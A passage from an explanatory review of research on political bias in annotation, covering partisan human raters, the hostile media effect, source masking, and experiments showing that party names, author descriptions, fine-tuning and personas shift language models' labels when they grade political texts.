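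The comments were not typical either. Kumar and colleagues drew half of them from those that Perspective scored between 0.5 and 0.8, because people in a pilot had disagreed most about comments with middling scores. A political difference could be larger or smaller on blatant abuse or harmless posts than on these borderline comments.

### Labels for news and political opinion

Toxicity is only indirectly political. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, asked about political content itself. Their 398 annotators read 2,050 statements from news articles and judged whether each one agreed with the view that global warming is a serious concern, disagreed with it or was neutral. Eight people labelled each statement. To estimate the effect of party, the researchers fitted a model with two main parts:

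**tendency to answer "agree" = stance of the statement + bias of the annotator**

Two cut-off points divide this tendency into "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". The model is hierarchical, meaning it treats each annotator's bias as a draw from a distribution whose centre depends on traits such as party and gender. Because the annotators labelled overlapping sets of statements, the model can distinguish a biased annotator from one who happened to receive many alarmed statements.

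Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as others to answer "agree". About 38% of the statements ended up with that label, so the effect amounts to one or two extra "agree" labels per hundred. Luo and colleagues had predicted the direction, reasoning that a person who doubts the threat should more readily see a statement as exaggerating it. Women were also 1.04 times as likely to answer "agree", so the party effect was hardly larger than the gender effect.

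The model gives each annotator one bias for all statements, so it can't show whether Republicans shift statements from left-wing outlets further than those from right-wing ones. In a severity rating, a constant shift would mean that the annotator is strict or lenient, but on a stance scale it is political because it moves every statement towards the same side.

For *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) asked people to label sentences from news articles as biased or impartial, a task closer to a bias rating. Ten people judged each of 1,700 sentences, which came from left-wing, right-wing and centrist American outlets. Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.21, but it was higher among people of similar ideology, particularly liberals.

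Liberals were the largest group among the 784 annotators, and the payment scheme may have given their shared view extra weight. Annotators also marked biased words, earning a small bonus for each word that someone else had marked and losing a small amount for each word that nobody else had. Because the pool had fewer conservatives than liberals, a conservative who marked a word that only conservatives would notice was more likely to be penalized. Spinde and colleagues recorded the outlet behind each sentence and the ideology of each annotator, which would allow a direct test of whether liberals and conservatives judged left- and right-leaning outlets differently, but they report only the differences in agreement.

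In a Dutch study, *DpgMedia2019*, Yeh, Loni and colleagues (2019) asked newspaper subscribers to rate the bias of articles in the previous day's paper on a five-point scale. They suspected that readers' politics would affect the ratings and considered correcting for it. But they found no significant difference in how often each political group chose each answer, and they kept the raw ratings. The exception was the extreme right, which called fewer articles partisan but supplied only 0.14% of the responses.

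The Dutch result is a counterexample to the claim that partisans always see bias differently, but it is weak evidence that they see it alike. Yeh and colleagues compared the groups' percentages without reporting a formal test, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18 even after they removed unreliable annotators and articles. The readers also chose which articles to rate, from a newspaper they paid for. If left-wing readers are lenient towards a left-wing paper and right-wing readers towards a right-wing one, both groups will report the same small amount of bias.

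Political groups differed more clearly when they had to guess who wrote a text. In *What Sounds “Right” to Me?* (Shen and Rosé, 2021), 158 people read 630 pairs of Reddit posts, each pair about the same politician, organisation or ideology, and chose which post was more likely to be by a left-leaning or a right-leaning author. Left-leaning and right-leaning annotators disagreed more often than any other groups compared, such as frequent and infrequent news readers. Annotators were also less likely to attribute an abusive post to their own side. For example, right-leaning annotators were less likely than liberals to think that a post calling Joe Biden a paedophile came from the right. A rater with this tendency could misidentify a text's political side before judging how biased it is.

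### Recent results on LGBTQ+ news and vaccines

Newer studies often give each item to one Democrat, one Republican and one independent. *Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025) used this design for 3,750 YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ news. Annotators labelled each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. Cohen's kappa was 0.48 between Democrats and independents, 0.41 between Democrats and Republicans and 0.40 between Republicans and independents. It was 0.45 between LGBTQ+ and other annotators, so annotators disagreed somewhat more across party lines than across LGBTQ+ identity.

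The lower figures for Republicans could reflect a political lean or less consistent labelling. Comparing Republicans' labels with each other would help distinguish these explanations, but each comment had only one Republican annotator. Pofcher and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each party's labels and ran all three on new comments. The Democratic and independent classifiers agreed with each other (0.67) more than either did with the Republican one (0.57). This suggests that the parties' labels differ in a way a classifier can learn, although the Republican classifier might also have been worse because its labels were noisier.

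Some annotators may also have interpreted the question differently. One comment thanked someone for a story about the poor treatment of trans people, and the Republican annotator labelled it negative while the other two labelled it positive. The negative label could reflect hostility towards trans people, but it could equally reflect a judgment that the story was sad.

Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, applied the same three-party design to 2,000 YouTube comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Annotators answered three questions: whose experience the comment described, whether that person was vaccinated and whether the comment expressed regret. The researchers tested whether the parties used the labels at different rates and also calculated kappa for each pair of parties:

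| Question | p-value for a difference in label rates | Democrat–Republican kappa | Democrat–independent kappa | Republican–independent kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose experience | 0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Vaccinated | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Party significantly affected only the first question, which is arguably the least political of the three. Even there the difference was small. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of a relationship from 0 to 1, works out to about 0.04. Neither measure shows a party difference on whether someone was vaccinated, even though the subject divided Americans sharply.

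The parties reported regret at similar rates, but Republicans agreed less with the other two groups about which comments expressed it. A test of overall rates can't detect this kind of disagreement, so its p-value doesn't settle whether the parties judge regret differently. If Republicans and Democrats each saw regret in 100 comments where the other group saw none, their rates would be identical. The kappas may reflect such a pattern, but each party had only 67 annotators, and a few careless ones could have lowered the Republican figures.

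### How much polarization is chance

With only three or five ratings per comment, some comments will seem to split annotators along party lines by luck. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, developed a test for this. It starts from a measure of polarization that looks for a second peak in the ratings of a comment:

**polarization = largest rise in the histogram, moving away from its tallest bar / height of the tallest bar**

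Suppose six conservatives rate a comment 1 and four liberals rate it 5. The tallest bar in the histogram of ratings has a height of six. Moving away from that bar, the count drops to zero and then rises by four at a rating of 5. Polarization is that rise divided by the height of the tallest bar, which is 4/6, or 0.67. Within each party, polarization is 0 because everyone gives the same rating. If party explains the split, polarization should fall when the researchers look at one party at a time.

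It might also fall for any small group, so the test needs a baseline. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos shuffle the annotators into random groups of the same sizes as the real ones, 100 times over, and calculate the average polarization within these random groups. They average over all comments that show some polarization and compare the real groups with the random ones:

**score = (polarization within the real group − polarization within random groups) / (1 − polarization within random groups)**

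A score near 0 means that the group is about as united as a random set of annotators. By this formula, a negative score means that the group is more united than expected by chance. The paper explains the signs the opposite way, so its significance tests are easier to use than its statements about direction.

In a sample of 60,000 comments from Kumar and colleagues' data, the polarization scores were 0.06 for conservatives, −0.04 for liberals and −0.06 for independents, none of them significant. This adds to the earlier null result because the method measures polarization comment by comment, so opposite disagreements on different comments can't cancel out as they can in an overall average. Black annotators had a significant score of 0.21, so the test could detect some group differences in these data.

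The measure may still have missed a political difference. It requires at least three ratings from a group, and because conservatives made up 27% of the pool, only about one comment in eight would have three or more conservatives among its five raters. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos did not test for political differences in the data from *Annotators with Attitudes*, where a difference was more likely.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found comments that remained polarized however they grouped the annotators. Having few annotators can produce this result even without hidden factions. Three people who answer 1, 3 and 5 produce the maximum polarization score of 1, because the gaps between their answers make each answer look like a separate peak. They conclude that up to 20 annotators per comment are enough for a reasonably reliable estimate, which is several times what most of these surveys used.

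### Other explanations for a party difference

Politics overlaps with age, race, religion and education, and a survey can only adjust for the traits it records. In the global-warming data, Democrats at first seemed 0.96 times as likely as others to answer "agree", but about half of that effect disappeared when Luo and colleagues added other traits to the model. Pofcher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse how party combines with race, age or income. Race and gender are less likely to confound the first study in *Annotators with Attitudes*, because neither was correlated with politics among its participants, but its analysis did not cover education or religion.

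Annotators also choose whether to take part. To attract a more diverse group, that study encouraged conservatives and people of colour to apply and varied the recruitment title to emphasise either free speech or hate speech. Conservatives who respond to an advertisement about free speech may hold stronger views on it than other conservatives do. Participants also rated the posts before answering the attitude questions, so the posts may have influenced their answers.

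Quality checks can also change the political mix of annotators. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) proposed removing annotators whose labels a language model could not predict from ten of their other labels. On two toxicity datasets, one of them from Kumar and colleagues, this filter generally kept a larger share of Democrats than of Republicans or independents. Democrats may have labeled more consistently, or the model may have been better at predicting their labels. In the second case, a filter meant to remove careless work would also remove political views that the model predicts poorly.

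The choice of texts matters at least as much as the choice of people. Pofcher and colleagues used classifiers to find rare and ambiguous comments, and Stanley and colleagues used a language model to find likely expressions of regret. Both are sensible ways to build a training set, but the resulting levels of disagreement don't apply to ordinary comments, and apply even less to chatbot answers, which are usually more polite. None of these party comparisons included chatbot answers, but large samples of partisans have since rated them directly.

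Even a perfectly representative survey would not show why ratings differ by party. A conservative who marks down a left-wing text may object to its wording, disagree with its claims, or be reacting to a guess about which side it came from. Experiments that randomly assign party labels to texts can help to distinguish these causes.

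## Experiments that change what human coders see

In surveys, raters differ in many ways besides politics, and texts differ in content as well as source. An experiment can remove the differences in content by showing every rater the same text, randomly attributed to a left-wing party for some and a right-wing party for others. With enough raters, the two groups have similar ages, religions and politics, so if their average scores differ by more than noise can explain, the label must be the cause.

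Researchers can't randomly assign raters' politics, however, so if a label shifts conservatives' ratings more than liberals', the reason could still be education or religion.

### Party labels on identical statements

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018), in *The impact of party cues on manual coding of political texts*, gave each of ten coders 200 statements about immigration with randomly assigned party labels. Coders were more likely to read a statement as pro-immigration when it was attributed to the Greens, and as anti-immigration when it was attributed to the populist radical right. Mainstream party labels had no detectable effect.

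Some party names are probably more informative than others. Most coders know where the Greens and the radical right stand on immigration, but a mainstream party's position is harder to predict. Coders can use a party's name this way without liking or disliking the party, so the result is evidence that they rely on party cues, not that they lean according to their own politics. In ordinary coding, where everyone sees the same true label, the cue would push all the coders in the same direction, and they would agree. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with language models in place of human coders.

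### Explicit and vague statements

In *Whose truth is it anyway?* (2025), van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues tested whether coders' politics affect their coding. They ran an experiment in the Netherlands in May 2022 and a close replication in the United States in January 2023, with 2,000 participants in each country. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan for the Dutch study.

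Participants read sentences on four issues and judged whether the party in each one was in favour, was against or had no stance. They saw either the party's name or just "X", and the sentences were either explicit or "underspecified" (too vague to settle the party's position), with both chosen at random. On immigration, the explicit American sentence was "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult", and the underspecified one was "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders".

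The researchers scored the answers under a strict and a lenient definition. Under the strict definition, "no stance" was the only correct answer to an underspecified sentence. Under the lenient definition, which they added after preregistration, they also accepted "in favour" or "against" for three of the four underspecified sentences. They measured ideological distance as the gap between a participant's position and the party's on a left–right scale from 0 to 10, and they measured political knowledge with a short quiz.

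| Prediction | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People further from a party identify its stance less accurately | Failed (coefficient of 0.002, in the wrong direction) | Failed (no effect) |
| Distance matters more for underspecified sentences | Opposite result under the strict definition: accuracy rose from about 30% to 40% with distance | Weak support under the lenient definition: accuracy fell by about 5 points with distance |
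| People further from a party read more stances into underspecified sentences | Support under the lenient definition only | Opposite result under the lenient definition |
| People who know more about politics also read more stances into them | No overall support | No overall support |
| Masking the party weakens the effect of distance | Failed | Failed |
| Masking the party weakens the effect of knowledge | Failed under the strict definition, some support under the lenient one | Failed |

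The paper is inconsistent about which country's finding on distance and underspecified sentences matched the prediction. Its results section identifies the Dutch finding, while its conclusion identifies the American one. The conclusion is right, because the prediction was that distance would reduce accuracy. The paper also describes a "clear effect" of political knowledge on underspecified sentences after reporting that the hypothesis about it lacked overall support. In the descriptive results, people with more knowledge were more often correct in the Netherlands but less often correct in the United States.

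The strict Dutch tests deserve the most weight because the researchers committed to that definition beforehand. In them, distance from a party never made people less accurate, and masking didn't change the effect of distance. This is good evidence that people of different politics can identify an explicit position equally well. It is weaker evidence about bias ratings, which require a judgment of fairness and leave much more room for opinion than labelling a position "in favour" or "against".

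Masking did help in one exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not preregistered. Underspecified sentences reduced accuracy by 45 percentage points compared with explicit ones when participants saw the party's name, but by 30 points when they saw "X". Since masking didn't weaken the effect of ideological distance, it probably helped people of all politics about equally, as expected if they shared the same beliefs about the parties. But participants still read a stance into 80% of the underspecified sentences with the party masked, compared with 85% when they saw its name, so most of the overinterpretation must have come from the wording or the issue.

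The researchers compared a real party name with "X" and never attributed a Republican sentence to the Democrats. The experiment therefore can't show how much readings of the same sentence would differ under opposite labels, a difference that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer measured.

### Four meanings of agreement and disagreement

Van der Velden and colleagues use two questions to interpret a set of labels: does the text have one correct reading, and do the annotators agree? The answers give four combinations:

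| | Annotators agree | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **One correct reading** | Valid agreement | Error or bias |
| **Several defensible readings** | Agreement produced by a like-minded sample | Valid disagreement |

Suppose ten raters all call a chatbot's answer on abortion unbiased. Their agreement is valid if almost anyone would say the same. But if all ten are liberals and ten conservatives would have objected, the agreement reflects who was chosen to rate. Kappa and alpha can't distinguish these cases. Adding raters with different politics can reveal that the sample was like-minded, but someone still has to examine the text and the raters' reasons to decide whether a new disagreement is an error or a defensible reading.

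Van der Velden and colleagues suggest that whether to train annotators to agree should depend on the study's purpose. Researchers comparing the stances of news outlets may need a fixed definition and annotators trained to apply it. Those studying how the public perceives a text should measure the disagreement instead. Bias ratings of chatbots serve both purposes, and a developer that trains its raters thoroughly may get consistent scores that don't match the public's perception.

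### The hostile media effect

People who feel strongly about an issue often think balanced coverage favours the other side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in refugee camps in Beirut. Students rated the coverage on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) through 5 (fair) to 9 (strongly biased in favour of Israel). The average rating was 2.9 among the 68 pro-Israeli students, 6.7 among the 27 pro-Arab students and 3.8 among the 49 neutral students.

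The two sides disagreed even about what they had watched. Pro-Arab students reported that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students reported 16% and 57%. A large gap in the bias ratings remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences. Partisans also applied different standards of fairness. Someone who believes the facts overwhelmingly support one side will consider an evenly divided report unfair, much like the conservatives in Stray and colleagues' study who disliked balanced answers on abortion.

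Choosing well-informed raters may make the problem worse. In both partisan groups, students who rated their own knowledge of the conflict more highly saw more bias against their side, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. These students also tended to be more emotionally involved, so knowledge may not have been the cause.

Later studies support the basic finding. Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, combined 46 results from 23 studies and found that opposing partisans' ratings of the same material differed by an average of 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). But the effect doesn't always appear. Before the Beirut study, Vallone and colleagues asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate articles after the 1980 election and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants felt strongly about either candidate. A panel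 of committed activists should therefore show a larger effect than a panel of voters who merely prefer one party.

All the studies in Krismer's analysis used scales that record which side a text favours. A severity scale such as the 0 to 1 scale of OpenAI's grader records only how biased the text is, which changes how the effect appears. Suppose two partisans each perceive every text as one point more hostile to their side than it really is:

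| Actual slant | Liberal perceives | Conservative perceives | Liberal's severity score | Conservative's severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 point right | 1 point left | 1 | 1 |
| 2 points left | 1 point left | 3 points left | 1 | 3 |
| 2 points right | 3 points right | 1 point right | 3 | 1 |

On the slanted texts, the effect produces opposite leans. On the balanced text, the two raters agree perfectly even though one thinks it favours the right and the other thinks it favours the left, and both appear slightly too strict. The Beirut averages would have looked similar. They were 2.1 and 1.7 points from "fair", which suggests nearly equal severity, but 3.8 points apart on the full scale. A severity study should therefore also record which side each rater thinks the text favours.

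The apparent author can also change how hostile a text seems. In an earlier experiment, described in *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025), partisans showed a strong hostile media effect when they thought a journalist had written an article on genetically modified food, and no effect when they thought a student had written it. The 2025 paper reports two American experiments with 1,197 participants in total. Everyone read the same balanced article about gun regulation, attributed at random to a journalist, an AI or both. Participants perceived less hostile bias when the article was attributed to an AI alone. This did not hold for people who already had positive views of AI, although the researchers had expected them to respond most.

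These experiments took place in September and November 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the size of the effect may have changed. They are still a reason to tell all raters the same thing about who wrote a text. If a study compares chatbot answers with newspaper articles and tells raters which is which, part of the difference in bias scores may come from the labels.

### How much masking removes

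Two experiments with news readers directly test masking. For *NewsLens 2020* (2021), Gallup and the Knight Foundation built a news website that presented articles from 11 outlets to 1,550 users during the 2020 presidential campaign. The site showed the outlet's name to a random group of users and removed it for the rest, even in the body of the article. Partisans who could see the source gave articles from outlets on their own side an average of 1.37 more stars out of five than articles from outlets on the other side. Among those who couldn't, the gap was 0.51 stars, a little under two thirds smaller.

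An earlier version of the site, which Gallup and the Knight Foundation describe in *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018), shows that the benefit depends heavily on the outlet. Its 3,432 users rated how trustworthy articles were on a five-point scale. Among those who saw articles without images, the averages were:

| Outlet | Democrats, source hidden | Republicans, source hidden | Democrats, source shown | Republicans, source shown |
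|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 3.26 | 3.31 | 2.10 | 3.95 |
| Breitbart News | 2.70 | 2.83 | 1.22 | 3.63 |
| The New York Times | 3.86 | 2.86 | 4.30 | 2.16 |
| Vox | 4.07 | 2.71 | 3.95 | 1.87 |

When raters couldn't see the outlet's name, Democrats and Republicans rated Fox News articles almost identically, but they remained one point apart on The New York Times and 1.36 points apart on Vox. A gap of 1.49 points also remained for the right-wing site 100PercentFedUp, so hiding the name did not close the partisan gap for every right-wing outlet.

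Users in both experiments chose which articles to rate, so Democrats and Republicans may have picked different Fox News stories. They also rated quality or trust instead of bias. The size of the remaining gaps is therefore uncertain, but masked ratings may still have a political lean.

Raters can often work out a text's side from its content, even when they don't know its source. For *In Plain Sight* (2019), Fan, White and colleagues had annotators mark biased passages in 300 articles, one each from Fox News, The New York Times and the Huffington Post on each of 100 events. Without knowing which outlet had published which article, the annotators also ranked each set of three from liberal to conservative. They reversed the outlets' expected order in only 17 of the 100 sets. Chatbot answers that argue for one side would be just as easy to place.

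Annotators can also react to a policy itself. Fan and colleagues noticed that some annotators marked policies they disagreed with as negative bias. For example, a liberal might flag a plain statement that a politician supports an anti-abortion law. Pairs of annotators later discussed their labels, and when they disagreed about whether a detail was relevant, they checked whether other articles on the same event included it. Raters of chatbot answers could similarly compare several models' answers to the same question, but they would still miss any detail that every model omits.

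### When the source is part of the meaning

Masking can also remove information that a rater needs. Luo and colleagues found that some statements in global warming coverage drew all three labels, "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". They concluded that the stance of these statements seemed to depend partly on who was speaking and what the speaker was responding to. Similarly, "Many immigrants are crossing our borders" is probably a complaint when it comes from a party that campaigns for tighter borders, but it may be an appeal for funds when it comes from a refugee charity, so a rater who uses the speaker's identity to interpret it is reading competently.

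Hiding the name of the company behind a chatbot does almost no harm when raters grade its answers, because they rarely need the name to understand the text. Hiding the names of the parties that an answer discusses is riskier. If a chatbot gives one party's tax plan three paragraphs and the other's one sentence, a rater who sees only "Party X" and "Party Y" can notice the imbalance but may not know which side benefits. If the chatbot attributes a policy to the wrong party, the rater cannot notice the error.

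## Experiments on language models used as annotators

The same label-swapping experiments are easier to run on language models than on people. A human coder who reads one statement under five party labels will notice that only the label has changed. A model starts afresh with each prompt, so researchers can collect its answer under every label and compare the answers directly.

Simply comparing a model's labels with human ones is less informative. *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024) reports that models are biased when they judge whether texts lean left, centre or right, but it assumes that its human reference labels are unbiased. If the annotators and a model share a political lean, this method counts the model's biased labels as accurate. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, compared how accurately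 seven models classified political stances. Accuracy differed mainly between datasets, and hardly at all between models or prompts. This may be because some datasets are harder or because their annotators had different politics.

A political lean in an AI grader could come from its training data, the names attached to a text, a role assigned in the prompt, or the prompt's definitions and examples. Experiments can vary these one at a time.

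### Training data

In an early study from 2023, Feng and colleagues found that the politics of a model's training text affected how well it detected hate speech and misinformation, and that further training could steer a model towards a chosen ideology (recounted in Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, 2025). This established that training data can affect how a model labels content, but today's AI graders are much more capable models that people instruct in plain language.

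AI systems can also learn from labels that other AI systems produce. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, had three small open models (Zephyr 7B Beta, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B) judge whether sentences from news articles contained biased wording. They labelled each sentence by majority vote and trained a separate classifier on 48,330 of the sentences. On two sets of human-labelled sentences, the classifier did about as well as one trained on human labels. It also scored 5 to 9% higher than each of the three models on a correlation-based measure of accuracy.

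Majority votes and a large training set can help a classifier outperform the models that labelled its data, but this averaging would not remove a political lean that all three models share.

To guard against political skew, Horych and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from five groups of outlets, running from left to right. After the labelling, they discarded sentences until exactly half of those in each group had the label "biased". The classifier therefore can't learn that one side is biased more often, but it could still learn a lower threshold for calling one side's sentences biased.

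Suppose 50 of 100 right-wing sentences and 50 of 100 left-wing ones are actually biased, but the three models flag 60 on the right and 40 on the left. The trimming leaves 40 flagged and 40 unflagged sentences on each side. The result looks balanced, but about seven of the flagged right-wing sentences are unbiased and about seven of the unflagged left-wing ones are biased.

The main results measure overall accuracy, so they are not evidence that the classifier inherited or amplified a political lean. The three labelling models date from 2023. Horych and colleagues left out GPT-4 to save money, although it did much better in their preliminary test.

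### Fine-tuning on harmless-looking answers

Developers often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of chosen examples. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found that fine-tuning can shift a model's political leaning even when the examples look harmless. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions and another on left-leaning answers to the same questions. The answers were in dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians.

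Both copies also shifted on subjects their training did not cover, such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, one moved an average of 0.19 to the right and the other 0.17 to the left. Another copy moved 0.15 to the left after training on fifty answers to workplace questions, written like a human resources consultant's advice. Even a copy trained on deliberately balanced economics answers ended up to the right of the original model.

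The researchers also used GPT-4.1, the model they were studying, to score the answers. As a check, they rescored the main results with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the new shifts correlated with the original ones at 0.98 to 0.99. The paper describes these graders as coming from three other providers, but only two do, because GPT-4o is an OpenAI model like GPT-4.1.

The graders could still share an error, but an error that affected the original and fine-tuned models' scores equally would not change the measured shifts. Scores also shifted slightly in the same directions in a test without an AI grader. On a set of opinion-survey questions, the original model had a partisan score of +0.05, which fell to +0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to +0.07 after left-leaning training.

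Graham and colleagues asked the models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The original model chose right-hand or similar options 47% of the time, the right-trained models 54 to 55% and the left-trained models 39 to 42%. They suspect that a shallow association between words explains the difference. If the effect carries over to grading, a fine-tuned model that has to say whether a text leans "left" or "right" could be biased toward one of those words itself.

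The study measured the models' own answers, not their grading of political texts, so it shows neither inheritance nor amplification by a rater. In the study, "amplification" means how much further fine-tuning moves a model than examples in a prompt do. The effect also varied. In Gemma 3 12B, the only other model fine-tuned, the shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved GPT-4.1's left shift, and the right-leaning copy remained significantly shifted on only two of ten subjects. A developer who fine-tunes a grader should still retest it for a political lean, even if the new training data seem unrelated to politics.

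### Party labels

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's party-label experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. The models received the same instructions and the same 200 Austrian statements about immigration as the ten human coders. Each model labelled every statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration, both with no party named and with each of four parties named.

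The table shows how a party's name changed the labels compared with no name. The figures are regression coefficients, and a positive one means that the name made favourable labels more likely:

| Party named | Human coders | Four models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +1.06 | +2.19 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 0.00 | +1.03 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −0.80 | −2.77 |

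The models shifted in the same direction as the human coders for the Greens and the Freedom Party, which is good evidence that they inherited the coders' reliance on party names. Vallejo Vera and Driggers also stress that the models reacted to mainstream parties but the human coders did not. This is convincing for the Social Democrats but not for the People's Party. The human estimate for the People's Party has a standard error of 0.20, so the 0.28 gap between it and the models' estimate could easily be chance.

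The table is weaker evidence than it appears that the models amplified the human effect, because coefficients in this kind of regression grow as the labels become less noisy. A model on its least random setting gives nearly the same label every time, so its coefficients would be larger than those for ten people who often disagree, even if the party names affected both equally.

Effects measured in percentage points also don't show clearly whether party names influenced the models more than the humans. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 46 percentage points for the models and 22 for the humans. The published version gives 14 points for the models, but it uses a simpler regression that ignores differences between statements, and the 14 is not strictly comparable with the humans' 22.

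The individual labels are clearer evidence that party names influenced at least one model more consistently than they influenced human coders. Adding the Social Democrats' name to statements that GPT-4o had labeled neutral without a party name changed 18% of the labels to positive and none to negative. Human coders' labels changed about equally often in both directions, as random variation would produce. Amplification therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

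Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. With that instruction, the names of the Greens and the Social Democrats made positive labels even more likely. Deleting a party's name before grading is therefore safer than asking a grader to disregard it, as long as the grader doesn't need the name to understand the text.

The effect also depended on the subject. On 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly about less divisive issues, the researchers found no systematic differences between the parties. This suggests that the models, like people, used a party's name as a clue to its known position rather than simply favouring some parties over others. If so, a bias grader would be most vulnerable on issues such as immigration, where the parties' positions are well known.

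Repeated runs would not have revealed the problem, because the Llama models gave almost identical annotations each time, with an alpha close to 1 under every party label. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment covered one country's politics in one language, so the figures may not hold for current graders.

### Named authors

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested slightly newer models and a different kind of cue. They used versions of o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Grok 2 and Mistral Large from November 2024 to January 2025. Each model wrote 50 short statements of "the right position" on each of 24 contested topics, including lockdowns, healthcare and Taiwan. All four models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements from 0 to 1. They rated every statement once with no stated author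 and nine times with one, such as "a person from China" or a particular AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

Attributing a statement to a person from China lowered the scores, most of all on international politics. Compared with no source, DeepSeek R1's average on that topic fell by 24 percentage points, Grok 2's by 14 and o3-mini's by 3. Mistral's 5-point drop was not statistically significant. The effect was much smaller across all topics, at 6 points for DeepSeek R1.

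Germani and Spitale conclude that the models score a text by how well it fits the views they associate with its author, and that the drop in scores is not simple hostility to Chinese people. In one case, DeepSeek R1 scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 0.85 when the author was described as "a person" and 0 when the author was described as "a person from China". It explained the 0 by saying that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 scored a call for universal public healthcare 0.95 from "a person" and 0 from "a person from the USA", citing the mismatch with the American system.

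In the Austrian experiment, a party's known position changed how models read a statement. In this one, a mismatch between the statement and its author's expected position lowered the score. A bias grader could make either mistake, by reading a vague sentence from a conservative think tank as hostile to immigrants, or by giving the think tank's defence of immigration a lower score because that position seems unusual for a conservative source.

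When the statements had no source attached, the models' average agreement with them was generally above 90%. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence that AI models are not ideologically polarised. But the statements were the models' own opinions, and four models with the same political lean would also agree with one another's statements.

The study had no human raters, so it can't show whether models inherit or amplify human raters' biases. Its scores measured agreement with a text, not how biased the text was, and the researchers did not write matching statements for opposite sides. It is still strong evidence that a few words about a text's author can change a model's score.

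Telling the models that an unspecified AI had written a statement, the most relevant cue for people who grade chatbots, changed their average scores by less than one percentage point. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release from the University of Zurich, recommends running each evaluation twice, with and without the source. This is a simple test for a bias grader, since the difference between the two scores directly measures how much naming the source affects the score.

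### Assigned political roles

A prompt can also give a model a persona, a short description of someone whose viewpoint it should adopt. Two 2025 studies from the same team have seemingly opposite conclusions about whether political personas change a model's labels.

*The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* by Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025) found that personas' political positions had almost no effect on a model's judgments of hatefulness. The researchers took 200,000 synthetic persona descriptions and had IDEFICS-3, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, complete a political questionnaire as each one. They picked 60 personas from the four corners of the resulting political map and had the model judge whether memes were hateful. On one set of memes, the average kappa was 0.86 between personas from the same corner and 0.85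 between personas from different corners. A second experiment, which used 40 personas with explicit left-wing or right-wing labels, produced some political clustering. On a second set of memes, kappa was about 0.85 within each side and 0.81 between them. On the first set, the averages were closer (0.91 and 0.88 within the two sides, 0.88 between them), although most of the pairs that agreed best were on the same side.

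The second study, the one by Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, used six models and 400 politically extreme personas per model. Its most revealing test involved 688 Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled as hateful towards political groups. The table shows the share of these posts that three text-only models flagged as hateful. The figures are simple averages over four left-wing targets, such as liberals and communists, and three right-wing targets, such as Republicans and conservatives:

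| Model | Attacks on the left, left personas | Attacks on the left, right personas | Attacks on the right, left personas | Attacks on the right, right personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 43.6% | 54.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50.8% | 39.0% | 44.2% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.1% | 49.1% | 57.5% | 68.5% |

With the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more posts regardless of which side the posts attacked. With the two larger models, personas on each side flagged more of the attacks on their own side.

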